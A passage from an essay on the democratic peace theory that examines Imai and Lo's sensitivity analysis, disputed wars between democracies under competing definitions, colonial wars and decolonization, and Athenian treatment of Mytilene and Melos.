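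To see why, suppose that smoking is harmless and only people with the gene get cancer. The cancer rate in each group is then proportional to the share of people with the gene, so for smokers to have nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, the gene must be nine times as common among smokers. If some people without the gene also get cancer, the gene must be more than nine times as common. For a risk ratio R, the Cornfield condition requires the hidden cause to be at least R times as common in the high-risk group and to multiply the risk by at least R.

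Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later derived a stricter condition. If a is the ratio of how common the cause is in the two groups, and b is the factor by which it multiplies the risk, it can explain R only if

ab/(a + b − 1) ≥ R.

Imai and Lo applied these conditions to Gartzke's data, which cover 1950 to 1992, using four measures of democracy. Here R is the rate of conflict in all other pairs divided by the rate in democratic pairs.

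| Type of conflict | R |
|---|---|
| War | 47.8 on one measure, infinite on the other three |
| Disputes with at least one death | 2.7 to 7.4 |
| All militarized disputes | 2.1 to 2.6 |

R is infinite when the data contain no wars between democracies. The 47.8 is the source of the paper's best-known claim, that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs than in others. This figure applies only to war. A far weaker hidden cause could explain the difference in ordinary disputes.

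The claim is also misleading if the hidden cause prevents war, because the ratio then applies to the pairs that lack it. If 1 percent of democratic pairs and 48 percent of other pairs lacked some condition that makes war impossible, war would be 48 times as common among the other pairs. Yet the condition itself would be less than twice as common among democratic pairs (99 percent against 52 percent). Such a condition would still have to be almost universal among democratic pairs and almost perfectly effective, but that is easier to imagine than a cause 47 times as common.

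None of the rival causes that Imai and Lo tested came close to explaining the peace in the full data. The next table shows the results for all disputes on one measure of democracy. R is 2.23 here, so both a and b would have to be at least 2.23 for a rival cause to explain the peace. The last column applies the stricter formula.

| Rival cause | a | b | Largest R it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
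| Financial openness | 1.28 | 2.10 | 1.13 |
| GDP | 4.45 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Great-power protection | 3.45 | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Trade dependence | 2.41 | 0.47 | None |

Trade doesn't explain the peace because countries that trade more with each other also have more disputes, perhaps because neighbors do more of both. The other three causes might together explain what none can explain alone. If they were independent and their effects multiplied, they could explain a ratio of about 1.6, still short of 2.23. But researchers measure all of these causes imperfectly, and a badly measured cause usually looks weaker than it is.

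The result also weakens in some subsets of the data. In the 1980s, R for all disputes fell to 1.36 on Gartzke's measure of democracy, and financial openness met the Cornfield condition, though not the stricter one. Imai and Lo also found three regions where a rival cause was strong enough to explain the lower rate of disputes: GDP in North America, trade dependence in the Middle East, and similar foreign policy interests in South America. On another measure of democracy, democratic pairs in Africa and the Middle East had about twice as many disputes as other pairs. These samples are small, and the African result reverses on Gartzke's measure. None of the regional samples contained a war between two democracies.

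### The comparison with smoking

Imai and Lo describe the link between democracy and peace as at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. That figure comes from dividing a ratio of about 47 by one of about nine. It does not mean that the evidence for the democratic peace is five times as good.

John Ioannidis and two colleagues criticized a closely related measure, the E-value, in 2019. They pointed out that it rises almost in line with the size of the association, so it adds little information, and that it does not show whether a strong enough hidden cause is likely to exist. Likewise, the ratio of 47 shows what a hidden cause would have to do, but judging whether one exists requires knowledge of international politics.

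The 47.8 is also much less precise than the ratio for smoking, which is based on a large number of cancer deaths. On the measure that produced the 47.8, wars between democracies appear only in the 1970s. If there was just one, adding a second to the data would halve R. A single observed war is also compatible with a true expected number as high as about 5.6, which would reduce R to between eight and nine, roughly the ratio for smoking.

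Doctors also had evidence that heavier smokers got more cancer, that quitting lowered the risk, and that tobacco tar caused tumors in animals. The closest equivalent for democracy is to follow pairs of states as their governments change. The fixed-effects studies were attempts to do this with very little data.

### What most specialists accept

Most specialists accept that democracies have fought each other less than other states have, and by more than chance would explain. Dafoe called this one of the most robust associations in international relations. Specialists agree less about the cause. In a 2017 review, Dan Reiter concluded that there was enough evidence to say that democracy causes peace between democracies. He had helped to develop the institutional account, so he was not a neutral judge, but the main rival explanations have not held up in reanalysis, which supports his conclusion.

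A sensitivity test like Imai and Lo's cannot show how democracy would produce peace. Trust between liberal governments and leaders' fear of losing office could each lead to the same result. The test also relies on how the datasets classify wars and governments, and there are so few wars between democracies that a single reclassification matters. It also cannot rule out that peace came first. If threatened states become less democratic, as Gibler argues, democracies will be at peace more often even if democracy does nothing to prevent war.

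Imai and Lo's result also supports only the dyadic claim. Their comparison group combines mixed dyads with pairs of autocracies, so R does not measure how often democracies fight autocracies.

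## Do doubtful wars and changing definitions undo the finding?

Critics have proposed at least 50 exceptions to the democratic peace, from the Athenian attack on democratic Syracuse in 415 BC to the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999. One genuine exception would disprove the claim that democracies never fight each other, but the claim that they rarely do could still be true if there were several.

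### Four definitions and five wars

Small and Singer, Doyle, Ray and the political scientist R. J. Rummel all drew the line between democracies and other states in different places.

| | Who can vote | Transfer of power | Rights | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Singer | 10% of adults | Not required | Opposition parties free to run | None |
| Doyle | 30% of men, or any man who acquires enough property | Not required | Legal rights, private property | Three years |
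| Ray | 50% of adults | At least one, through an election | At least two independent parties | None |
| Rummel | Two-thirds of men | Not required | Speech, religion, organization, equality before the law | Three years |

Ray's rule sets no minimum age for a democracy, but a country cannot qualify until its voters have replaced one ruling party with another. So the rule leaves out India for the first thirty years after independence, when the Congress party won every national election.

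The next table shows whether both sides in five disputed wars met each definition.

| War | Small and Singer | Doyle | Ray | Rummel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, 1812 | No | No | No | No |
| United States and Spain, 1898 | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Britain and Finland, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turkey and Cyprus, 1974 | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| India and Pakistan (Kargil), 1999 | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |

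The War of 1812 is the easiest to dismiss as a war between democracies, because very few British adults could vote and the crown still had a say in the choice of ministers and in decisions about war.

Spain in 1898 let all adult men vote, but officials rigged the elections so that the two main parties took turns in office. The monarchy also kept considerable power over parliament, so Spain's status under Small and Singer's rule is unclear. Altman and colleagues quote Spiro's observation that Doyle dates liberal Spain from 1978, while another scholar, using Polity, counted it as a democracy in 1898. Even the United States is a doubtful case under Ray's rule, because most women could not vote and Southern states were shutting out Black men.

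Britain and Finland pass all four tests, but they hardly fought. Britain declared war in December 1941 because its Soviet ally wanted it to. Britain's main attack on Finnish territory, an air raid on the port of Petsamo, had come four months earlier. The case counts as a war only in datasets that pair every member of one wartime coalition with every member of the other.

Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, five days after a coup there. The coup government soon fell, and a constitutional government was back in office when Turkey attacked again in August. Under Small and Singer's rule, whether this was a war between democracies depends on which attack one considers. Cypriot voters had never replaced a ruling party, so Ray's rule excludes the war. The three-year rule excludes it too, since Turkey's army had loosened its control of the government only the year before.

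Kargil is the hardest case for the theory. In 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and the Correlates of War project lists the fighting that followed as a war. Pakistan's army planned the operation, and people still dispute how much the elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew about it. Doyle requires an elected government to control its army, so Pakistan fails his test. Ray's rule, published the year before, has no such condition. Kargil was therefore a rare test of a definition published before the war, and under that definition India and Pakistan were two democracies at war. Some datasets don't show this because they score each country by its government at the end of the year. Pakistan's army overthrew Sharif in October 1999, so they record Pakistan as an autocracy for the whole year.

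Definitions of democracy written after the fact are open to suspicion. In a 1998 exchange published by the Independent Institute, the critic Ted Galen Carpenter accused Rummel of redefining democracy whenever someone pointed to a warlike one. Ray was more careful than Rummel. He granted that democracy is a matter of degree, so the claim is that states above a certain level of democracy have not fought each other, and he argued for a simple threshold with a reason behind it. But he too proposed his threshold while working through a list of wars that seemed to contradict the claim.

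Even if all the doubtful cases of the twentieth century count as wars between democracies, the difference remains large. If a tenth of the 606,056 dyad-years in Altman and colleagues' data were between democracies, about 58 of those would be at war at the average rate. The doubtful cases add up to six: four for Britain and Finland, and one each for Cyprus and Kargil. Democracies would still have fought each other about a tenth as often as the average pair. The share of dyad-years between democracies is invented and the world wars inflate the average, but there would have to be far more doubtful cases to erase the difference.

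### Woodrow Wilson and Imperial Germany

In *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace*, Oren (1995) argued that Americans adjust their idea of democracy so that friendly countries resemble the United States and rivals do not. No list of wars can settle whether he is right, but if he is, the democratic peace is partly circular, because some countries count as democracies only because they are America's friends.

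Oren's main example is Woodrow Wilson. As a professor in the 1880s, Wilson admired the German state and thought Prussia had come closer than any other country to perfecting public administration. In April 1917, as president, he asked Congress to declare war on Germany and said that no one could trust an autocracy to keep faith in a partnership for peace. Germany's constitution had changed little in between. All adult men elected its parliament, but the emperor chose the chancellor, who stayed in office after losing a vote of no confidence in 1913. In Oren's view, the standard for judging governments had changed, with less weight given to good administration and more to elected control of the executive. This made Germany look as unlike the United States as possible.

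The example is weaker than it looks. In his 1887 essay on administration, Wilson also wrote that a republican could copy a monarchist's office methods without becoming a monarchist, so he had not mistaken Prussia for a democracy. And Germany's generals did gain power over policy during the war. Wilson clearly went from admiring Germany to condemning it, but it is less clear that he ever reclassified it.

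The usual reply to Oren is that researchers now use fixed numerical scores. Polity scores Germany by the same rules in 1890 and in 1917, regardless of who its friends were. Ray adds that researchers can, without agreeing on which governments are "truly" democratic, ask whether states with certain visible features, such as competitive elections and wide suffrage, behave differently toward each other.

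This answers the charge that scholars relabel their country's enemies, but the choice of features may still be biased. According to *Shifting perceptions of democracy*, a blog post on Oren's article, Oren thinks the criteria measure how similar a country is to the United States. Polity's score, for example, ignores how many adults can vote, which makes the United States look more democratic in the years before women and Black Southerners could vote.

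### Replacing the label with a score

In their 2018 working paper, Altman and colleagues used the average of two states' V-Dem scores and the gap between them to estimate

log odds of war = −0.043M + 0.030G + other factors,

where M is the average and G the gap, apparently in hundredths of V-Dem's scale. If a is the score of the more democratic state and b the score of the other, then M = (a + b)/2 and G = a − b. Substituting these gives

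log odds of war = 0.0085a − 0.0515b + other factors.

Almost all of the effect depends on the less democratic state's score. Raising that score by ten points cuts the odds of war by about 40 percent, while raising the other state's by the same amount increases them by about 9 percent, which is probably too small to distinguish from no effect. By this estimate, a dictatorship is no safer when the democracy it faces becomes more democratic.

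The paper's "risk region" and "zone of peace" lead to the same conclusion. Altman and colleagues mark their boundaries with sloping lines on a graph of each pair's average democracy score and the gap between its two scores. The average minus half the gap is the lower score, b. A pair is therefore in the risk region if its less democratic member scores 0.25 or lower, and in the zone of peace if that member scores at least 0.60. The odds of war were about 40 times higher inside the risk region than outside it, and no pair in the zone of peace went to war.

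The published version, *An interactive model of democratic peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2021), studies disputes in which someone was killed. It again found less conflict between states whose average democracy score was high. Contrary to the usual theory, it also found that states with quite different scores can be peaceful if their average is high enough. But a high average limits how far apart the scores can be. Two states that average 0.8 can differ by at most 0.4, as when one scores 1.0 and the other 0.6. A complete dictatorship averages only 0.5 even with a perfect democracy, so the finding does not extend to dictatorships.

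Having similar governments was not enough to keep two countries at peace either. The World's *Checking in on democratic peace* (2021), a newsletter's account of the article, reports that clear autocracies seldom fought each other, but that similarity did little to prevent war between pairs in the middle of the scale. The working paper, by contrast, puts every pair of dictatorships in the risk region.

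Scores do not settle the arguments over particular wars. In the working paper, the two warring pairs with the highest averages were Poland and Lithuania in 1920 and Turkey and Cyprus in 1974. Lithuania scored 0.59, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.64, yet it was an electoral autocracy under a related classification, meaning that it held multiparty elections but fell short of democracy. No pair with an average above 0.61 went to war, but the researchers found that limit by looking at the data, and V-Dem revises its scores every year. Still, the main pattern does not depend on Polity or on one threshold. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), Democracy Action Lab's review of the field, concludes that the most sophisticated statistical work supports democracy as a primary cause of peace between "similarly-democratic states".

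### The clashes and threats of 2025 and 2026

India and Pakistan fought again from May 7 to 10, 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-held Kashmir. They exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between them since Kargil, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls it a "near-war". The deaths fell far short of the usual threshold of 1,000 for a war. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in July 2025 and again in December.

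V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies all four countries as electoral autocracies. On that basis, neither conflict is an exception to the democratic peace, and both fit the finding that similar governments can still fight. Under Ray's rule, India and Pakistan might well count as democracies, since both hold multiparty elections and voters in both have changed the government. Even then, their clash would be a serious dispute between democracies and not a war.

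The American threats of 2026 fit the theory less well. In January, the White House said military force was an option for acquiring Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. President Trump also said a military operation against Colombia sounded good to him. He later ruled out force over Greenland and invited Colombia's president to Washington. V-Dem counts Denmark as a liberal democracy, with one of the world's three highest scores, and Colombia as an electoral democracy.

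V-Dem also still counts the United States as a democracy, but for the first time in over 50 years it no longer counts it as a liberal one. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the quality of elections, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Its score for legislative limits on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still reflects the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues also mark the United States as a borderline case that might still belong among the liberal democracies.

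Threats without an attack count against the idea that democracies trust each other too much to threaten force, but not against the weaker claim that they rarely fight wars with each other. The institutional account can explain such threats more easily, since Hegre and colleagues found that legislatures are among the institutions that restrain leaders, and Congress was restraining the president less. But defenders of the theory could also use that explanation as an excuse. By Polity's score, the United States had already fallen below the threshold for democracy in January 2025. If American troops had landed in Greenland and fought a war with Denmark, the war would have counted as one between two democracies under V-Dem but not under Polity.

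Many other countries are near the cutoff for democracy, so their classification is uncertain. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is that there were 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with a range of 74 to 95. The number of pairs of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 2,701 to 4,465.

### Recognition by the stronger state

A good democracy score does little to protect a weak state if the government threatening it doesn't see it as a democracy. Risse-Kappen (1995) argued that democracies largely create their own friends and enemies by judging which states are democratic. Officials and voters in the stronger country make these judgments, and the crises Owen studied show that they can be badly wrong. Colombia's elections satisfied V-Dem's experts, but the American president still threatened the country.

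New democracies are most at risk from this. In 1849 the people of Rome had just driven out the pope, elected an assembly by a vote of all adult men and declared a republic. France, itself a republic with an elected president, sent an army. French legislators had approved the expedition believing it would restore order and keep other foreign powers out of Rome, but its commanders distrusted republicans and attacked the city. Small and Singer listed this war as one of their "marginal exceptions". Under Doyle's and Rummel's rules it does not count, because the French republic was less than three years old and the Roman one lasted only five months.

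## Are democracies more peaceful overall once colonial wars are counted?

The dyadic claim is that democracies rarely fight each other, so it doesn't apply to a people whose government no powerful democracy recognizes as democratic. Such a people can expect to be safer around democracies only if the monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful toward everyone, is true. Researchers have tested the monadic claim mostly on wars between recognized states, so their tests mostly leave out the colonial wars that critics consider the strongest evidence against it.

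### Taking part in wars and starting them

In most counts since Quincy Wright's, democracies take part in about as many wars as other states. But these counts do not show who attacked. If autocracies start most of their wars with democracies, democracies could fight as often as other states and still be less dangerous.

Using directed dyads, Reiter and Stam reported in 2003 that dictatorships dominated by one person were especially likely to start disputes with democracies, while democracies were not especially likely to start disputes with them. Dictators therefore seem to cause part of the conflict in mixed dyads, but that does not make democracies peaceful in general. Stephen Quackenbush and Michael Rudy also used directed dyads in 2009 and found no support for the monadic claim that democracies are more peaceful overall. In a 2006 review of the field, Harald Müller and Jonas Wolff judged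 that any general effect of democracy was small.

Even a lower rate of starting conflicts can mislead. Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017), in *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, studied 423 cases between 1951 and 2006 in which one state started a crisis with another. They counted an act as starting a crisis if it made another country's leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher risk of fighting. Their summary statistics imply these rates:

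| Type of state | Directed dyad-years | Crises started per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 370,533 | 3.3 |
| Mixed regimes closer to democracy | 91,615 | 5.1 |
| Mixed regimes closer to autocracy | 136,995 | 2.9 |
| Autocracies | 398,876 | 5.3 |

Democracies started crises about 40 percent less often than autocracies, but about 37 percent of their potential targets were other democracies. If democracies had started no crises with each other, their rate against everyone else would have been 3.3/0.63, or about 5.2 per 10,000, almost exactly the autocracies' rate against all targets. Restraint toward each other could therefore explain nearly all of the difference, as in the example of ten states. If democracies did start some crises with each other, their rate against non-democracies was lower than 5.2. The table also isn't adjusted for distance or strength.

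The regression does take account of them. Let a be the democracy score of the state that might start a crisis and b the score of its target, both from 0 to 20. Goldsmith and colleagues estimated

risk index = 0.022a + 0.026b − 0.003ab + other factors,

where a higher index means a higher probability of a crisis. One more point of democracy in the first state changes the index by 0.022 − 0.003b. Against a full democracy the change is −0.038, so more democratic states are less likely to start a crisis. Against a complete dictatorship it is +0.022, so they are more likely to start one. The sign changes when the target scores about 7, which is in the autocratic half of the scale. Goldsmith and colleagues wanted to explain peace between democracies and drew no conclusion about the monadic claim. Still, their estimates count against it for the most autocratic targets.

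One study split democracy into three parts: political competition, limits on the executive, and public participation. Only competition, meaning an organized opposition with a real chance of replacing the leader, consistently reduced crises with democracies. In a simulation of neighboring countries with other factors set at risky levels, moving from low to high competition cut the yearly chance of starting a crisis with a full democracy by about 3 percentage points.

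The researchers argue that this happens because leaders expect the opposition to attack a bad decision. It is hard to defend a crisis with a democracy as right, necessary and winnable, and easier to defend one with a dictatorship. The opposition may even attack a leader for doing nothing about a dictatorship, as Republicans did when they called President Truman soft on communism. The estimates fit this account, since competition had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero when the opponent was a complete dictatorship.

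### Votes for women

Joslyn Barnhart and three colleagues made a stronger case for the monadic claim in their 2020 study "The Suffragist Peace". They combined data on conflicts between countries with the results of many survey experiments, in which women were on average less willing than men to support the use of force. They concluded that democracies became more peaceful, both toward each other and toward other states, once women could vote.

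The exclusion of women from voting could explain why early democracies fought so much. This is hard to test because many democracies gave women the vote around the two world wars, when much else was changing. Other results are mixed. Hegre and colleagues found that the extent of the right to vote had no separate effect on fatal disputes. Goldsmith and colleagues found no consistent effect of participation, but when they used a different dataset, states with more participation appeared to start fewer crises with every kind of target.

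### Who counted as a state

Whether a colonial war appears in these studies depends on which countries counted as states. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War project counts a country as a member of the state system only if Britain and France had both sent it diplomats ranked chargé d'affaires or higher. The two largest colonial powers therefore helped determine which of their own wars would later count as wars between states.

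Italy's wars with Ethiopia show the effect of this rule. The project classifies the war of 1895–96, which Italy lost, as extra-state because Ethiopia did not enter the state system until 1898. It classifies the war that began with Italy's invasion in 1935 as interstate. A researcher who used only interstate wars would miss the earlier one.

Colonial wars were also more common than interstate wars. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) counted an average of 9.3 new colonial wars per decade between 1816 and 2003, compared with 5.0 new interstate wars. Yet he quotes the Correlates of War researchers' complaint that hundreds of publications had used their list of interstate wars and hardly any had used their list of extra-state wars. Laffey and Barkawi are right here to object that researchers treat the sovereign state as fixed.

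### How many colonial wars democracies fought

MacDonald combined the extra-state list with two datasets on guerrilla and unequal wars, then added 18 wars from encyclopedias and histories. His list covers wars that European states, their settler offshoots and other great powers fought outside Europe against peoples without recognized states. A war qualifies if at least 1,000 people died in it, counting both sides. The appendix, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, lists 186 wars in 193 entries, because each colonial power that fought in a war gets a separate entry.

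| Colonial power | All entries | Begun in 1945 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 74 | 8 |
| France | 38 | 7 |
| United States | 18 | 0 |
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 16 | 1 |
| Spain | 13 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 10 | 1 |
| Portugal | 8 | 3 |
| Italy | 5 | 0 |
| Six others | 11 | 4 |

In 12 of the 18 American wars, the opponents were American Indian peoples.

Democracies account for about 91 of the 193 entries, or 47 percent. MacDonald counts a state as democratic if it scores at least 7 on Polity's scale, a score Britain first reached in 1880. Britain's 33 earlier wars on the list therefore count as wars by a non-democracy. Doyle dates liberal Britain from 1832. Using his date for Britain alone would reclassify 25 of those wars as wars by a democracy and raise the democratic share to 60 percent.

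About half the entries are wars of conquest, and the rest are campaigns against revolts. In the wars of conquest, it is hard to argue that democracies were only responding to an aggressor, as Reiter and Stam's results suggest they often were in disputes with dictators. The colonized people may have fired first in the revolts, but they were fighting a government that already ruled them by force.

These totals do not show that democracy made states more likely to fight colonial wars. Britain had the largest empire, so it had the most frontiers to fight on and the most subjects who might rebel. A count also gives every war the same weight, even though the wars on the list range in length from Britain's one-day campaign against the Indian state of Gwalior in 1843 to the Dutch war in Aceh, which lasted more than thirty years.

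### Did democracy make the difference?

Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, tested whether democracy itself was linked to colonial war. They divided the record into colonial, imperialist and postcolonial periods because they thought the nature of these conflicts had changed. They found a positive link between democracy and colonial war, but it disappeared once they controlled for other factors. After World War II, democracies fought colonial wars less often than non-democracies.

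A positive link between democracy and colonial war can disappear once we account for which states have empires. Suppose five of ten democracies and five of forty non-democracies have overseas empires. Every state with an empire fights six colonial wars in a century, and the others fight none. Democracies then average three colonial wars each and non-democracies 0.75, a fourfold difference. Among states with empires, there is no difference, since democracies and non-democracies both fight six.

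Whether this comparison is fair depends on how states got their empires. In 1989 the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that Parliament's control over the crown after 1688 made lending to the British government safer, so it could borrow more cheaply. Cheap credit helped pay for the navy. If representative government made Britain better at building an empire, comparing it only with other empires hides part of that government's effect. The comparison also doesn't change how many peoples democracies attacked.

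Ravlo and colleagues also offer a reason to expect democracies to fight more colonial wars than other states do. Gleditsch and Hegre had argued that war should be most likely between a democracy and a non-democracy, and colonial powers commonly saw the peoples they fought as undemocratic. This defense of the theory makes it hard to test with colonial wars. If democracies fought more of them, that would fit the theory, but its defenders could also welcome finding no link between democracy and colonial war, as a sign that democracy was not to blame.

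### Letting colonies go

Decolonization allows a better comparison, because every colonial power had to decide whether to fight to keep its colonies. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, studied wars of independence between empires and their colonies from 1900 to 1994 and found that democratic empires were significantly less likely to fight them. The colony's form of government had no significant effect, so the result is monadic rather than dyadic.

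This seems to conflict with MacDonald's list, on which Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Israel account for 19 of the 24 entries that began in 1945 or later. But these countries, mainly Britain and France, held most of the remaining colonies, so they had more opportunities to fight. Britain gave up more than a dozen African colonies after 1945, and only Kenya is on the list, though Britain also fought in Eritrea, which it ran after taking it from Italy. Most of France's sub-Saharan colonies also became independent without a war on the list. By contrast, Portugal, a dictatorship until 1974, fought in three of its five African colonies.

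MacDonald's list also leaves out most empires outside Europe. For example, it excludes China's conquest of Tibet, which the Correlates of War project lists as an extra-state war. Including more such wars would raise the number of colonial wars by non-democracies after 1945.

Goldsmith and He attribute the restraint of democratic empires mainly to limits on the executive, and give less weight to mass politics and political competition. Nine years later, Goldsmith and later co-authors found nearly the opposite for crises between states, where competition mattered and limits on the executive had no clear effect. The results may differ because the studies cover different kinds of conflict. An opposition party may find it easy to condemn a crisis with another democracy but risky to demand that the country give up a colony. A parliament that has to pay for a long colonial war can object to the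 cost without taking a position on independence. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

The colony's type of government made no difference, which fits the imperial view better than the liberal account. The liberal account implies that a democratic empire should be more reluctant to fight a colony with an elected government. But few colonies had elected governments with much power, so there may have been too few cases to reveal an effect.

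### Which claim do colonial wars refute?

Colonial wars barely weaken the dyadic claim, because few of the opponents would meet any of the usual definitions of democracy. The closest cases are the Boer republics and the Philippine Republic of 1899, which fought the United States and had a partly elected congress. None would meet Ray's or Rummel's standard for the right to vote.

The dyadic claim, that democracies rarely fight each other, survives partly because nobody has scored how democratic most of the peoples fought in colonial wars were. The Sotho of southern Africa, who fought Britain in 1851–52 and again in 1880–81, debated public questions in open assemblies of men. They had a hereditary king, so they were not a democracy in the modern sense. But Britain in 1851 let only a minority of men vote and would fail most of the same modern tests of democracy.

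The monadic claim, that democracies fight less than other states, is hard to defend for the whole period since 1816. Studies of interstate wars give it weak support at best, and adding colonial wars raises the totals of Britain, France and the United States more than those of most autocracies. A narrower claim is that a state becomes more peaceful if it becomes more democratic and nothing else changes. Colonial wars do not refute this claim, but before 1945 they do not support it either, because finding no link after adding controls does not show that democracy reduced war. The evidence after 1945 does support it, but only for a short period in which few states still had colonies.

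### Why colonial wars became rare

Ravlo and colleagues speculate that democracies fought fewer colonial wars after 1945 because people had begun to see non-Europeans differently. If they are right, the change took time to affect policy. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium fought every colonial war on MacDonald's list that began between 1945 and 1956, including wars to restore colonial rule in Indonesia and Indochina. Only nine wars on the list began after 1956. Portugal fought three of them, Britain two, South Africa and the Soviet Union one each, and Israel the last two.

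Loss of power may also explain why some empires gave up colonies without a war. Goldsmith and He found that declining empires were less likely to fight their colonies, which fits Britain after World War II. But power does not explain every case. The United States gave the Philippines independence in 1946, when it was the strongest country in the world. Congress had promised this in 1934, partly because American farmers wanted to stop competing with duty-free Philippine sugar. Portugal, though much weaker than Britain or France, fought for its African colonies for more than a decade.

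Portugal also allows a comparison of the same empire under two governments. Army officers overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974, and all of Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975, although the country's strength had hardly changed. The officers acted largely because they were tired of fighting the colonial wars, and the new rulers began to negotiate without having won an election, so this is not clean evidence that democracy ended the wars.

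The end of empire explains most of the fall in the total number of wars. Once a colony became a recognized state, any later war against it counted as an interstate war, and a government that had left could no longer face a colonial revolt there. But this does not explain why democratic empires fought less often while they still had colonies. That was probably due to some combination of limits on leaders, changing beliefs and the burden of staying, but the published results do not separate these causes.

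Whether colonial wars appear to have disappeared also depends on when the list ends. MacDonald left out the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq because they were unresolved in 2003, although the Correlates of War project lists both as extra-state wars. Including them would give the United States two entries since 1945 instead of none.

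## How democratic Athens treated weaker cities

Surviving arguments from Athens in the fifth century BC give some evidence of how voters decide to coerce a weaker people, which counts of colonial wars do not. Athenian citizens met in an assembly and voted in person on wars, treaties and the punishment of rebels. The historian Thucydides, an Athenian general who went into exile in 424 BC, described several of the assembly's debates. He wrote the speeches himself, keeping as close as he could to what the speakers had said, so they are evidence of the arguments but not transcripts.

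### From alliance to empire

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens formed a naval alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where the members kept their treasury. Some members supplied ships, and others paid tribute in money. Many switched from ships to tribute because their citizens disliked serving abroad. Thucydides thought these members were to blame for their own weakness. Their tribute built up the Athenian navy, and when they later tried to leave the league, they had no fleet to resist Athens.

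Naxos tried to leave the Athenian-led Delian League in about 470 BC, and Athens forced it back in. Thasos revolted in 465 over a mine and some trading posts, and after a siege of more than two years it lost its walls, ships and the mine. Athens moved the league's treasury to its own citadel in about 454. By 431, when the Peloponnesian War against Sparta began, the islands of Chios and Lesbos were the only members that still had their own fleets. Athens put garrisons and officials in some of the other cities, required their most serious court cases to come before Athenian juries, and gave Athenian settlers land it had seized from rebels.

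The Athenian leader Pericles put the income from the allies at about 600 talents a year. A talent was 6,000 drachmas, and a rower earned up to one drachma a day, so a warship with 200 men cost about a talent a month. The allies' money could therefore keep 100 ships at sea for six months. Many of the rowers were poor citizens. Pseudo-Xenophon, an anonymous Athenian critic of democracy, wrote that trials of allies in Athens also brought in court fees, harbor dues and rent from visitors. He said the visitors had to flatter ordinary Athenians, because any of them might be on the jury. Rich Athenians gained too, and some owned estates on allied land.

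The allies had no vote in the Athenian assembly. After 451 BC a child needed two Athenian parents to become a citizen, so even the children of an ally and an Athenian could not vote. Athenian voters could therefore tax the allies without giving them equal rights. In Fearon's model, voters find conquest most attractive when they can do this.

### Mytilene, 427 BC

Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, was ruled by a wealthy few (an oligarchy), had its own fleet and paid Athens no tribute. It revolted in 428 BC. Athens besieged it and raised 200 talents by taxing its own citizens to help pay for the siege. When food ran short the next year, the defenders gave heavy weapons to the common people for an attack on the Athenians. Once armed, the people refused to obey and threatened to make their own terms with Athens unless the leaders shared out the remaining grain. The leaders then surrendered,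 on condition that the Athenian general Paches harm nobody until envoys had put Mytilene's case in Athens.

The assembly voted in anger to kill all the men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many citizens thought the decision cruel. The envoys and their Athenian supporters persuaded officials to reopen the question.

Cleon, the most influential politician of the day, defended the order. He told the Athenians that their empire was a tyranny over unwilling subjects, that pity would destroy it, and that the common people of Mytilene had joined the revolt and deserved the same punishment as the leaders. His opponent Diodotus said the assembly was not a court and should consider only what served Athens, not pity. He argued that a rebel city expecting a massacre whenever it surrendered would have no reason to surrender early, so Athens would pay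 for a longer siege and capture a ruin that could pay no tribute. He also argued that the common people in every city were friendly to Athens. If Athens killed those who had forced Mytilene's surrender, the common people elsewhere would side with their leaders in the next revolt.

Diodotus won narrowly on a show of hands. A second ship set out about a day behind the first, and its crew ate while rowing and slept in turns. It arrived after Paches had read the order but before he had carried it out.

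The Athenians still executed the men Paches had identified as ringleaders. The surviving text gives their number as just over a thousand, which some scholars think is a copyist's mistake. Athens also took Mytilene's fleet, tore down its walls and divided most of Lesbos into 3,000 plots, of which 2,700 went to Athenians chosen by lot. The islanders kept farming the land and paid each new owner 200 drachmas, or 90 talents in total, a year.

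The second debate saved most of the city's men because it gave anger time to fade and made voters think about later revolts. It did not establish that Athens had no right to kill them. Diodotus's case depended on Mytilene being worth more to Athens alive, so it could not have protected a city that was of no use to Athens. Mytilene also had envoys in Athens and terms of surrender that delayed the punishment.

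### Melos, 416 BC

Melos, a small island that traced its origins to Sparta, had never joined the League. Athens raided it in 426 BC and soon afterwards listed it as owing 15 talents of tribute, though there is no record that it paid. In 416 Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers, half of them from allied cities. Melos's leaders did not let the Athenian envoys speak to the people, so the two sides talked in private.

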